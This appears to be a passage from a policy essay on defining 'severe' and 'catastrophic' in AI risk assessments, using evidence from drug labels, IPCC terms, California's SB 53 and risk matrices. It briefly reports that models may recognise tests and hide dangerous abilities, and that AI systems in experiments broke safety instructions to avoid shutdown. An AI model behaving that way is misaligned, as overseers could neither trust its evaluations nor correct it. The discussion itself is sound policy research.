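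These errors are large enough to affect decisions. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who saw the equivalent figure. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%.

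All these studies measured how likely people thought a side effect was, so the research on medical leaflets provides a lot of evidence about "rare" but very little about "severe". The studies don't establish how bad a side effect must be before a patient would call it "severe", which a panel would need to know to choose a threshold that matched ordinary use. A patient who reads about "severe headaches" might imagine a day in bed or a trip to hospital.

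Readers can also be misled when an expert's evaluation is more favorable than their own would be. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, examined two journal articles on Abilify, a drug for people whose depression persists on another antidepressant. Both abstracts called the drug "well tolerated". In the trials, 25% of patients on Abilify developed akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still, compared with 4% of those on a placebo. The researchers' standard for "well tolerated" may have been reasonable, but a doctor who read only the abstract couldn't tell whether it matched the patient's.

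### What people think approval means

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new prescription drug in the United States. The agency may approve a drug that has serious side effects or helps only a little if it judges that the benefits outweigh the harms. It may also approve a drug because it lowers cholesterol, before anyone has shown that the drug prevents heart attacks.

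In an online trial, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin randomly assigned 2,944 American adults to receive one of three explanations about drugs, then asked them to choose between pairs of drugs (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). Henry (2011) reports in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* that 39% of participants believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Many people also believe approved drugs have no serious side effects, according to Schwartz and Woloshin's conclusion, quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*.

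Brief explanations of what was still uncertain led people to make better choices. Explanations without advice worked as well as those that told people what to do. This suggests that an assessment panel, which is not allowed to recommend policies, could still help readers make decisions by explaining what its evidence leaves uncertain.

Part of the confusion comes from how the FDA uses the word "effectiveness". US rules require drug advertisements to include a true statement about "effectiveness". Most people would expect that to cover how well the drug works, but according to Schwartz and Woloshin, the FDA interprets the word as what the drug is for. An advertisement can therefore meet the requirement without any figures on how many patients the drug helped.

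The word "safe" can lead readers to mistake "acceptable" for "free of danger", and the trial is the closest available evidence that people make this mistake. It is weaker evidence that people treat "not shown to be unsafe" as "safe", because the FDA requires companies to submit evidence from drug trials and does not rely only on the absence of known problems. But the participants' belief about side effects also overlooks the possibility of undetected harm. A drug can pass its trials and turn out years later to cause harm that was too rare or too slow for the trials to detect.

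Readers could more easily mistake a finding of no danger for proof of safety with AI than with drugs, and they would have less reason to. Developers mostly judge the adequacy of their own safeguards, and their models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a company reports that its testers found no dangerous ability, the testers may have looked in the wrong place, or the model may have hidden the ability. A member of the public who has learned to trust drug approvals might give the company's statement the same weight, though nobody seems to have tested whether people do this.

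### The same words in other languages

The international AI panels write for governments worldwide, so their words have to keep their meaning in translation. The best evidence on this comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments and attaches numerical ranges to its probability words. For instance, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%.

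*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) reports almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

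The experimenters randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, as readers of the reports can. The other also saw the numerical range beside the word each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's estimates matched the IPCC's definitions more often and differed less between speakers of different languages.

The IPCC's choice of ranges caused part of the mismatch. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a second analysis, which based new ranges on how Americans use the same words in daily life. About 40% of British and Australian participants' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the official ones, so most estimates fell outside even the new ranges.

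Translation can also introduce errors. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, compared 110 psychology students in London with 84 in Jinan, China. They noticed that the Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students read it as a probability of zero. The researchers used a better translation for their main comparison, but large differences remained. The typical Chinese student put "likely" at 50% and "very likely" at 70%. Only 6% of the Chinese students ranked the IPCC's seven phrases in the intended order, compared with 37% of the British students.

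The researchers repeated the study with 185 people in two city parks and got broadly similar results, though this time the British participants were vaguer about the phrases for low probabilities. One of them, thinking aloud, chose a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

These studies tested only words for likelihood. Translators of "severe" and "catastrophic" may have a harder job, because they have to match both the evaluation and the size of the harm. The Chinese error was easy to find because the IPCC had published a number for "unlikely". If a translator of the UN panel's report chose a word much stronger or milder than "severe", there would be no number to check it against.

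### Few studies of AI wording

There is little research on how people read AI risk findings. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which some participants read that an AI risk is "severe" and others read "serious", "catastrophic" or a number. There also seem to be no studies of officials, the readers for whom the panels write. Three AI studies from 2026 are closely related.

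*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested language that attributes human abilities to machines, such as "the model wanted to". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading passages written in the style of public discussion. The immediate effects on their opinions were modest. This result may not apply to "catastrophic", because a reader can discount "wanted" as a figure of speech, whereas "catastrophic" is the main point of the sentence it appears in.

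*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the United States, found that most knew about failures they could see for themselves, such as false statements by chatbots, but many were unaware of problems in how companies build their systems, such as questionable data collection. The survey didn't ask how people interpret "severe", but this difference in awareness may affect it. Readers compare a harm with others of its kind, so someone who mainly thinks of AI risks as wrong answers from a chatbot might picture a severe risk as a very wrong answer.

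The third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Before and after the event, the researchers asked people how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. The researchers note that comparatively little work examines how audiences assess these risks. People who attend such a talk are hardly typical of the public. They also heard a whole evening of arguments, so any change in their views can't be traced to particular words.

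### California's law in summary

Published summaries provide more direct evidence because anyone can compare them with the original. The comparison shows what a writer left out, but not whether the writer misunderstood the text or whether readers were misled.

SB 53's definition counts both deaths and serious injuries towards its threshold of more than 50 people, limits its $1 billion threshold to property, and applies each threshold to a single incident. *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the definition as a risk of "more than fifty deaths" or of damages above a billion dollars. It omits serious injury, the single-incident limit and the restriction to property. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, wrote in its newsletter that the law covers incidents "causing injury to 50+ people". That version omits deaths and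 the word "serious", and "50+" includes exactly 50 people, whereas the law requires at least 51.

Three invented cases show which omissions matter. In each, an AI agent damages no property. It acts without human oversight, which meets one of the law's other conditions.

| Event | SB 53 | Brookings' version | MultiState's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |
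| Sixty separate attacks kill one person each | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic | Probably not catastrophic |
| One attack slightly injures 60 people | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The Brookings version is too narrow for the first case and too broad for the second. MultiState leaves out deaths, which is harmless because no sensible reader would think that an attack counts if it injures people but not if it kills them. Leaving out "serious" is worse, because 60 minor injuries would then count as a catastrophe. The newsletter includes "serious injury" further down, so the mistake mainly affects people who read only the key points at the top.

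Both writers had to be brief, but that only partly excuses them, since the law firm Goodwin fits death, serious injury, property damage and the single-incident requirement into one sentence. Even Goodwin loosens the definition slightly. It introduces the routes to harm that the law requires, such as help with biological weapons, with the words "scenarios such as", which presents legal conditions as examples.

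### Headlines about the UN report

The UN panel wrote in July 2026 that the gap between AI's growing capabilities and "effective risk management methods may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Business Standard's headline for the Reuters story was that "Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks". beSpacific's *UN*, a short notice on a research blog, used nearly the same words in its headline, but its text never mentions a catastrophe. Allwork.Space's *UN Panel Warns Unchecked AI Progress Could Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2026) used "could" instead of "may", which makes little difference.

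Taken literally, these headlines are weaker than the panel's sentence. Something that may lead to a catastrophe already poses a catastrophic risk, so saying that it *may* pose one adds further uncertainty. But few readers are likely to read a headline that closely, and "catastrophic risks" attributed to the United Nations probably sounds at least as alarming as the original.

The word "unchecked" matters more. It keeps part of the condition stated by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, since AI kept in check would presumably be less dangerous. But the panel was writing about a shortage of methods, and adds that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. "Unchecked" suggests that the methods exist and governments have failed to use them. The headline writers may have found the word in an earlier paragraph of the executive summary, where the panel writes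 that "rapid, unchecked deployment" presents "considerable risks". If so, they combined the cause from one sentence with the adjective from another.

The headline of Shein (2026), *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, includes no condition. The quoted words come from a United Nations (2026) press release, in which Bengio says that as AI grows more capable, science cannot guarantee that it won't cause such harm. Shein mentions the growth in capabilities when paraphrasing Bengio, but calls the lack of a guarantee a "startling conclusion" of the assessment itself.

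Replacing "cannot guarantee that it will not" with "could" is the reverse of treating "not shown to be unsafe" as "safe". An engineer who hasn't inspected a bridge can't guarantee that it will stand, but hasn't found a crack either. Most people who read a headline saying the bridge could collapse will think of a crack. The AI headline has some support, because the panel also reports laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Those experiments are evidence of a fault, but not of how much harm it would do.

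These examples show that a summary can change a threshold or omit a condition within days of a finding's publication. They are few and were not chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often journalists get such findings wrong.

### From a warning to a call for action

Readers may also take a panel's adjectives as advice. The UN panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but other parts of the UN have no such restriction. In a speech at the launch, published by the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." He presented this as his own view, calling it "my message" and a lesson he drew from the report.

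That distinction is harder to see in the UN's coverage for the public. UN News (2026) published an explainer on the panel's report, which says the window for effective global governance "remains open but may not stay that way for long". The UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) ran the same text under the title *AI explained*, with a subtitle on why the world needs to act now. Someone who saw only that page could easily believe that 40 scientists had called for immediate action.

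This is evidence that people attach advice to a panel's findings, but not that readers find advice in the adjectives themselves. A minister who thinks the panel wants new laws may have got the idea from "catastrophic", from Guterres or from the subtitle. Researchers could isolate the adjective's influence by giving officials the same finding with and without it and asking what they think the panel recommends.

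Such a test would also have to include the panel's own prose. The panel writes in its executive summary that realising AI's benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance", and that some of those benefits require "dedicated investments and policies". An official could reasonably read these statements as recommendations.

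## Defining the words by number

Readers would have to guess less if the panel that wrote "severe" had also defined it. A panel could define the word with a single cut-off or a scale of several levels. It could also drop the adjective and give the probabilities of harms of several sizes.

### Cut-offs, scales and exceedance statements

A *cut-off* is one number at which a word starts to apply. If a panel defines a severe attack as one that kills at least 100 people, it can report the chance of such an attack. But an attack that kills 101 people then gets the same label as a pandemic.

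A *graded scale* has several named levels, each with an *anchor*, a description or range of numbers that fixes what belongs there. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used one to survey 272 AI experts in late 2025. Their scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
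| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

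For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they put an average of 21.5 points on "catastrophic", assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards.

Other scales label the same event differently. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, a hospital attack with 60 deaths is "substantial", the middle level of five. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), it is "tragic", the second of six levels, and "severe" starts at 700 deaths. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, whose scale *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites, uses "severe" for 101 to 1,000 deaths. In an example in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a single death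 is enough for the top level. Readers therefore need to know which scale the writer used.

An *exceedance statement* gives the probability of harm above each of several stated sizes and uses no adjective. If *H* is the number of deaths, it reports

*G*(*x*) = P(*H* ≥ *x*)

for a few values of *x*, such as 100, 10,000 and 1 million. The forecasts of hospital deaths that Ruth and Marco agreed on, in the invented case, took this form. Plotted for every value of *x*, the figures make a loss exceedance curve, which Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, recommends comparing with the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to take.

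A cut-off gives one point on this curve. A scale with probabilities gives differences between points, because the chance of a harm of at least *a* but less than *b* is *G*(*a*) − *G*(*b*). A panel that has worked out the curve can therefore produce both, but a reader who has only the cut-off can't recover the scale or the rest of the curve.

### "Serious" and "severe" in medicine

Drug regulators distinguish between "serious" and "severe", which are close to synonyms in everyday English. A guideline agreed in 1994 by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States defines a side effect as *serious* if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, leaves them with a lasting disability, or causes a birth defect. Doctors can add other important events at their discretion. *Severe* describes intensity. A mild heart attack is serious because the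 patient goes to hospital, while a severe headache that passes by the evening isn't.

Because of this distinction, a company can't avoid reporting a reaction by arguing that it was mild. In a drug trial, the company must tell regulators within 7 days about an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days about any other serious one. An AI panel could make the same distinction. The UN panel, for example, uses "severe" both for a boy's distress and for a group of incidents that includes deaths. The panel could keep "severe" for the distress and use "serious" for a listed set of outcomes.

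Cancer trials also grade side effects from 1 to 5, using criteria from the US National Cancer Institute. Some anchors are measurements, and others are mostly adjectives:

| Grade | General meaning | Anaemia (grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood) | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild | Below normal, but at least 10 | Mild pain |
| 2 | Moderate | 8 to 10 | Moderate pain that limits tasks such as shopping |
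| 3 | Severe, but not immediately life-threatening | Below 8 | Severe pain that limits washing or dressing |
| 4 | Life-threatening | Life-threatening | Not used |
| 5 | Death | Death | Not used |

The grades let researchers report what share of patients had side effects of grade 3 or worse, so doctors can compare drugs tested in different countries. They also let researchers measure how well raters agree, which nobody can do for "severe" in the AI reports because the raters would have no common scale.

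The agreement between raters is far from perfect. Researchers measure it with a coefficient that is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between patients rather than raters, so 1 means perfect agreement. Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues (2026) report in *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data* that earlier studies of the cancer scale found values from 0.46 to 0.71, which they call "only moderate". A published scale in the protocol for the same trial, *Evaluating the use of the EORTC patient-reported outcome measures*, would make those values "fair" to "good", so the words for agreement also depend on the cut-offs chosen.

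Wintner and colleagues partly blame the criteria, which often rely on "mild", "moderate" and "severe" without defining them. The criteria also mix how bad a symptom is with how much treatment it needs.

Their trial, with 1,013 patients in ten countries, tested whether clinicians' grades agree more when they can see the patient's own answers to a questionnaire. Two doctors or nurses graded each patient separately on the same day, and they saw the answers for about half the patients. When they saw the answers, they agreed significantly more on 13 of 17 symptoms. The largest gains were for memory problems (0.176 on the coefficient) and irritability (0.161), which are hard to observe. Agreement did not change significantly for pain, rash and nerve symptoms, and it got slightly worse for diarrhoea, which the criteria already grade by counting bowel movements. The gains don't prove that the grades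 became more accurate, since two raters who read the same misleading answer will also agree.

More specific anchors help too, though not always by much. Wintner and colleagues cite a study in which a scale written for a particular setting, together with training, raised the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.80. But in *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, a scale designed for newborns raised exact agreement between two trained observers only from 56% to 63%.

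A scale also doesn't help with harms that the rater never notices. In *Patient Versus Clinician Reported Symptoms Agreement in Advanced Metastatic Bladder Cancer Patients*, patients reported fatigue more than twice as often as their clinicians did (53.3% against 23.4%), and insomnia more than four times as often. In *Exploring differences in symptomatic adverse events assessment between nurses and physicians* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), much of the disagreement between the two groups was about whether a side effect had occurred. Nurses detected more side effects than physicians, but the grades the two groups gave differed significantly only for fatigue.

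### One sentence, rewritten three times

Bengio and colleagues warn that some risks "could be severe if they materialise". This warning covers several risks, so putting numbers on it requires picking one. The example here is biological attacks in which an AI model gives the attackers substantial help, and the risk counts as having materialised if at least one person dies. All the probabilities below are invented.

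| Deaths in the worst attack of the next five years | Chance | Chance if any such attack kills someone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 5% | 100% |
| At least 100 | 2% | 40% |
| At least 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| At least 1 million | 0.1% | 2% |

The panel could define "severe" with a cut-off and write, "There is a 2% chance of a severe AI-assisted biological attack in the next five years. 'Severe' means at least 100 deaths."

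With the death counts from the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, it could write: "There is a 3% chance that the worst attack will do substantial harm (1 to 99 deaths), a 1.9% chance of severe harm (100 to 1 million deaths) and a 0.1% chance of catastrophic harm (more than 1 million deaths)."

The exceedance statement would be: "There is a 2% chance of an AI-assisted biological attack in the next five years that kills at least 100 people, a 0.5% chance of one that kills at least 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of one that kills at least 1 million."

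A minister who reads the original sentence learns that something very bad might happen, but not how bad or how likely it is. The version with a cut-off gives her a probability she can compare with others. If the panel put the chance of a severe AI-assisted cyberattack at 6%, she would know that the cyberattack was three times as likely as this event. But she couldn't tell whether to prepare for a few hundred casualties in one city or for a pandemic.

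The graded version tells her that the chance of an attack on the scale of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000. It doesn't help with the middle of the range, because "severe" stretches from 100 deaths to 1 million. If her country's hospitals would start to fail at around 10,000 deaths, she can't find the chance of that. (The chance of a "severe" attack has also changed from 2% to 1.9%, with no change in the forecast, because the scale puts the largest attacks in a category of their own.)

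From the exceedance statement, she can read the answer to her question about hospitals, which is 0.5%, and work out where most of the expected deaths come from. Even if each attack killed only the minimum number for its row, the expected toll would be about 1,042 deaths, and 1,000 of those would come from the 0.1% chance of a million or more. A minister who read only "a 2% chance of a severe attack" would not know this.

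However, three probabilities are harder to remember than one adjective, and a journalist writing a headline will add an adjective anyway. A panel could put a defined word next to the figures, since readers of climate findings understood probability words better when the numbers appeared beside them.

### What numbers make possible

Published numerical definitions help readers compare findings. The experts surveyed put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, while Saeri and colleagues give the estimates from forecasting tournaments as 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. In the survey, a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, whereas the tournament estimates required about 800 million deaths. Without these definitions, readers would have taken the whole gap for a disagreement about the facts. The definitions may not explain all of it, because specialists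 also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

Numbers can also show what experts disagree about. In the survey, typical scores clustered around "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. A government could use that information to decide which research to fund.

The UN panel has to report every year, so it also needs a way to keep its findings comparable between editions. If it called a risk "serious" in one edition and "severe" in the next, readers couldn't tell whether the danger had grown or a different person had drafted the paragraph. If it instead reported that the chance of at least 100 deaths had risen from 2% to 3%, they would know that the forecast had changed. This works only if the panel uses the same thresholds every year. If it needed to change them, it could publish one edition with both the old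 and new thresholds.

### How severity levels can put risks in the wrong order

Many organisations combine a severity scale with a likelihood scale in a grid called a *risk matrix*, and colour the cells from green for low priority to red for high. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows the levels to be expressed as words such as "severe", examples such as a single death, or numerical ranges. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in 2008 that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

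Krisper retells one of Cox's cases, which uses a risk matrix from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks are frequent enough for the top likelihood level, but severity depends on the size of a single spill. The first leak therefore counts as negligible and gets a medium rating overall, while the second gets a high one. An engineer who followed the matrix would deal with the second machine first, even though it leaks less than a fifth as much fuel per week.

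The errors are worst when the most harmful events are also the rarest. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's argument with a four-cell matrix. In the example, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, 0.5 separates low from high, and every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. It is high on one scale and low on the other, so the matrix rates it medium, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.035. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix rates it low, although its risk is 0.14, four times as large. Every "medium" hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every "low" one, so a random ranking would be better than the matrix's.

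AI risks plausibly follow a similar pattern, with many small frauds and very few disasters. Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the proof. Cox's basic requirement is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. The lowest-likelihood row therefore can't contain a red cell, because it includes events with almost no chance of happening. Two further conditions, which rule out sudden jumps from green to red and inconsistent colouring, make the whole row green. A matrix that met these conditions would give the lowest priority to a pandemic that could kill a billion people, if its likelihood fell in the lowest band.

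In practice the problem may be smaller. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood, using data from 1987 to 1996. The worst infections were by far the rarest, which is the condition under which Cox's argument applies. The matrix still correctly ranked the "medium" infections above the "low" ones, although the largest risk in the "low" group was 1,000 times the smallest. It ranked infections incorrectly only when the researchers added hypothetical ones based on a curve fitted to the data. They advise people to keep using matrices, but not to let them determine decisions.

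Averaging the levels causes a related problem, because the steps between them may not be equal. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) points out that the 0-to-5 severity ratings in a database of AI incidents establish only an order. Saeri and colleagues average their levels and report the same mean, 3.49 out of 5, for dangerous capabilities and for competition between AI developers, although the chances of catastrophe were 21.5% and 16.6%. An event that is certain to be at level 4 and one that has an even chance of level 3 or level 5 both average 4, but the first might kill 100 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million. Readers can avoid the problem by using the probabilities, which Saeri and colleagues also publish.

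### Cliff edges and thin evidence

Any cut-off treats nearly identical cases differently, which matters most when money depends on the result. In the car industry, according to Krisper, giving a borderline hazard a slightly lower score can move a component down one safety class and halve the effort needed to develop it. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to argue about the score. Scales can also have gaps. On the scale in the expert survey, a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

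An exceedance statement mostly avoids this, because no label changes at 100 deaths. Someone still has to choose which sizes to list, and a list that started at 10,000 deaths would leave out most attacks. But powers of ten are an obvious convention, and a reader who cares about 5,000 deaths can still see that the answer lies between the figures for 1,000 and 10,000.

False precision is a more serious worry. The rewritten sentence needed invented probabilities because nobody has good ones, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no figure for biological attacks for the same reason. If a panel published "0.5%" based on a few experts' hunches, ministers might treat it like a measured accident rate. Saeri and colleagues warn that their own percentages summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. Their range for the 21.5% figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects the spread of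 opinion in the panel, so it wouldn't reveal an error that all the experts shared.

But a panel can define a word without estimating a probability. It could write, "An attack that kills at least 10,000 people is possible, and we cannot say how likely it is." This avoids false precision and is far more informative to a minister than "could be severe". If experts can roughly estimate the probability, the panel could give a wide range, such as 0.05% to 2%. The objection therefore applies to numerical forecasts made on poor evidence, but hardly at all to numerical definitions.

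### Harms that resist counting

Deaths and dollars are easy to count, so a panel that defined its words by number might neglect harms such as lost privacy or a corrupted election. Descriptive anchors partly solve this problem. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, sorts losses of control by whether people could contain them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes Apollo's three bands: "deviation", which causes harm without national consequences; "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and difficult, but not impossible, to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. These bands would suit the safety report's chapter on loss of control, where permanence matters more than the exact number of deaths.

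It is much harder to equate different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues put permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, but acknowledge that it might belong nearer to 100 million. Their financial figures also look odd, because equating a $100 billion loss with a million deaths values each death at $100,000, compared with $20 million in California's law. They also note that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. Some of the survey's high probabilities of "catastrophe" may therefore be forecasts of very expensive events that kill few people.

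Reporting each kind of harm separately would solve this but make the summary longer. A panel would also need to ask the people who suffer the less visible harms, since cancer clinicians agreed more about memory and mood when they could see what patients had reported. Some harms will still fall outside the scale's categories. The survey included questions about the welfare of AI systems, but none of its ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system, and several experts said their low ratings reflected the framing of the question. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts. Readers can see an omission like this more easily in a published scale than in an undefined adjective.

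### Convenient thresholds and borrowed numbers

A panel might also choose thresholds to suit the evidence it has. In the expert survey, "catastrophic" first meant a loss of at least $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised this to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year and because researchers on global catastrophes tend to use at least $100 billion. The change was reasonable, since few people would say they are already living through a catastrophe. But a panel could use the same method to adjust a definition until the findings looked as alarming or as calm as it wanted. Saeri and colleagues admit that small changes to their anchors could move some risks across the 10% line in their headline finding.

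In clinical trials, researchers guard against this by registering what they will measure before they see the results. A panel could likewise publish its definitions, with reasons, before it collects any forecasts. An exceedance statement also leaves less to adjust, because moving one of the listed sizes doesn't change the curve.

The last worry is that a number meant for describing findings could become law. Neither international AI panel has set a threshold for "severe", so no legislature has copied one from them. But numbers do get reused for purposes they weren't meant for. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* used California's definition of a catastrophe as a benchmark for a whole year of cybercrime, and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case took their definition partly from New York's law.

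A document can even use the same number both as a reference point and as a limit on tolerable risk. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use 10% only as a "descriptive reference level" for comparing risks, but in their conclusion they write that a catastrophic probability of at least 10% would be "unacceptable" under most frameworks for governing risk.

A panel can reduce this danger by stating what each number is for, though lawmakers in a hurry may ignore the statement. Exceedance statements work better because they contain no single threshold to copy. A lawmaker who wanted a threshold would have to choose a number of deaths and a probability, and then explain the choice to voters.

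## Leaving the thresholds to governments or the public

A panel that doesn't want to define "severe" can publish its forecasts and let others define the word. Scientists would estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it might kill. A body with a mandate, such as a legislature, would then decide how many deaths count as severe and how much protection is adequate. The argument for this arrangement is strong, but its record on AI is poor. In 2024, governments committed to work on thresholds, but two years later companies were still setting their own.

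### The argument from democratic authority

The argument has five steps:

1. Evidence alone can't settle where "severe" starts to apply, because the answer depends partly on how much people mind different harms.
2. When officials rely on a finding that uses the word, the result can be laws and spending that change people's lives.
3. People should have a say in value judgements that affect them in this way, either directly or through representatives they can remove.
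4. The members of a scientific panel don't represent the public, and voters can't remove them.
5. So the panel shouldn't settle the threshold on its own authority.

In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) defend a similar view about research on well-being. They think researchers have three options with a thick term. Researchers can strip out the evaluation and use the word as a technical term, as Nagel hoped; make the value judgement themselves and argue for it; or let a legitimate political process settle it, which at a minimum means taking account of the values of the people the research may affect. A panel that wrote "in this report, 'severe' means at least 100 deaths" would be taking the first option. If it argued that 100 deaths are morally grave enough to deserve the word, it would be taking the second.

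Alexandrova and Fabian object to the first option because scientists have a duty to anticipate how others will misuse their work, and a technical definition does nothing to meet it. They object to the second because it can impose the researchers' values on people who don't share them. A psychologist who traces a definition of happiness back to Jeremy Bentham hasn't shown that the people in the study would accept it. Alexandrova and Fabian do accept a technical definition in theoretical work far from policy, and they let researchers choose for themselves when a result holds on any definition. Neither exception covers a borderline harm in a report written for governments.

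The third step of the argument is the most open to dispute. People leave many value judgements to experts without complaint. Engineers choose safety margins for bridges, for example, and few voters mind as long as an elected government gave the engineers that job. So the argument shows only that scientists need a mandate to set a threshold. The UN General Assembly could give its panel that mandate, but so far it has told the panel to avoid prescribing policy.

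Leaving the choice to governments is also different from leaving it to the public. Many UN member states don't hold free elections, so their officials have no better claim to speak for the people affected than the scientists do.

### Google DeepMind's deferral to society

In Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, Shah and colleagues write that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" when its scale falls between a car crash and the end of humanity. They call the decision "the purview of society", guided by its tolerance for risk and its idea of harm.

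It is reasonable for a company to leave the meaning of "severe" to society, since a developer that set its own threshold could put it wherever its products would pass. But Shah and colleagues don't explain how society is to decide, and they treat governance questions that need wider public engagement as outside the scope of their paper. Meanwhile, the first step in the company's strategy against misuse is to check whether a model can cause severe harm, and its staff can't choose the tests without some idea of what counts as severe. Shah and colleagues also seem to defer to society only on the word "severe". They describe how a company would argue that its safeguards reduce risk to "adequate levels", but they don't say who decides what is adequate.

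*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had to supply its own definition of severe harm because DeepMind had left the threshold to society. The definition therefore came from six people who each worked on the review for about one day a week.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing its model or had published it only as research. Leaving the threshold undefined does little harm in a research paper. If DeepMind did use it to decide on release, the company could have given a provisional figure and still deferred to society, for instance by treating 100 deaths as severe until a government chose another number.

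### What companies and governments agreed in Seoul

Governments had already taken on part of this job at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced there that 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

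That phrase contains three evaluative words and doesn't specify who decides which risks are intolerable. According to the surrounding text, the companies decide, with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. American officials might therefore advise OpenAI on which risks are intolerable. Officials in Kenya have no particular role, though Kenyans may use the same models and could die in the same pandemic.

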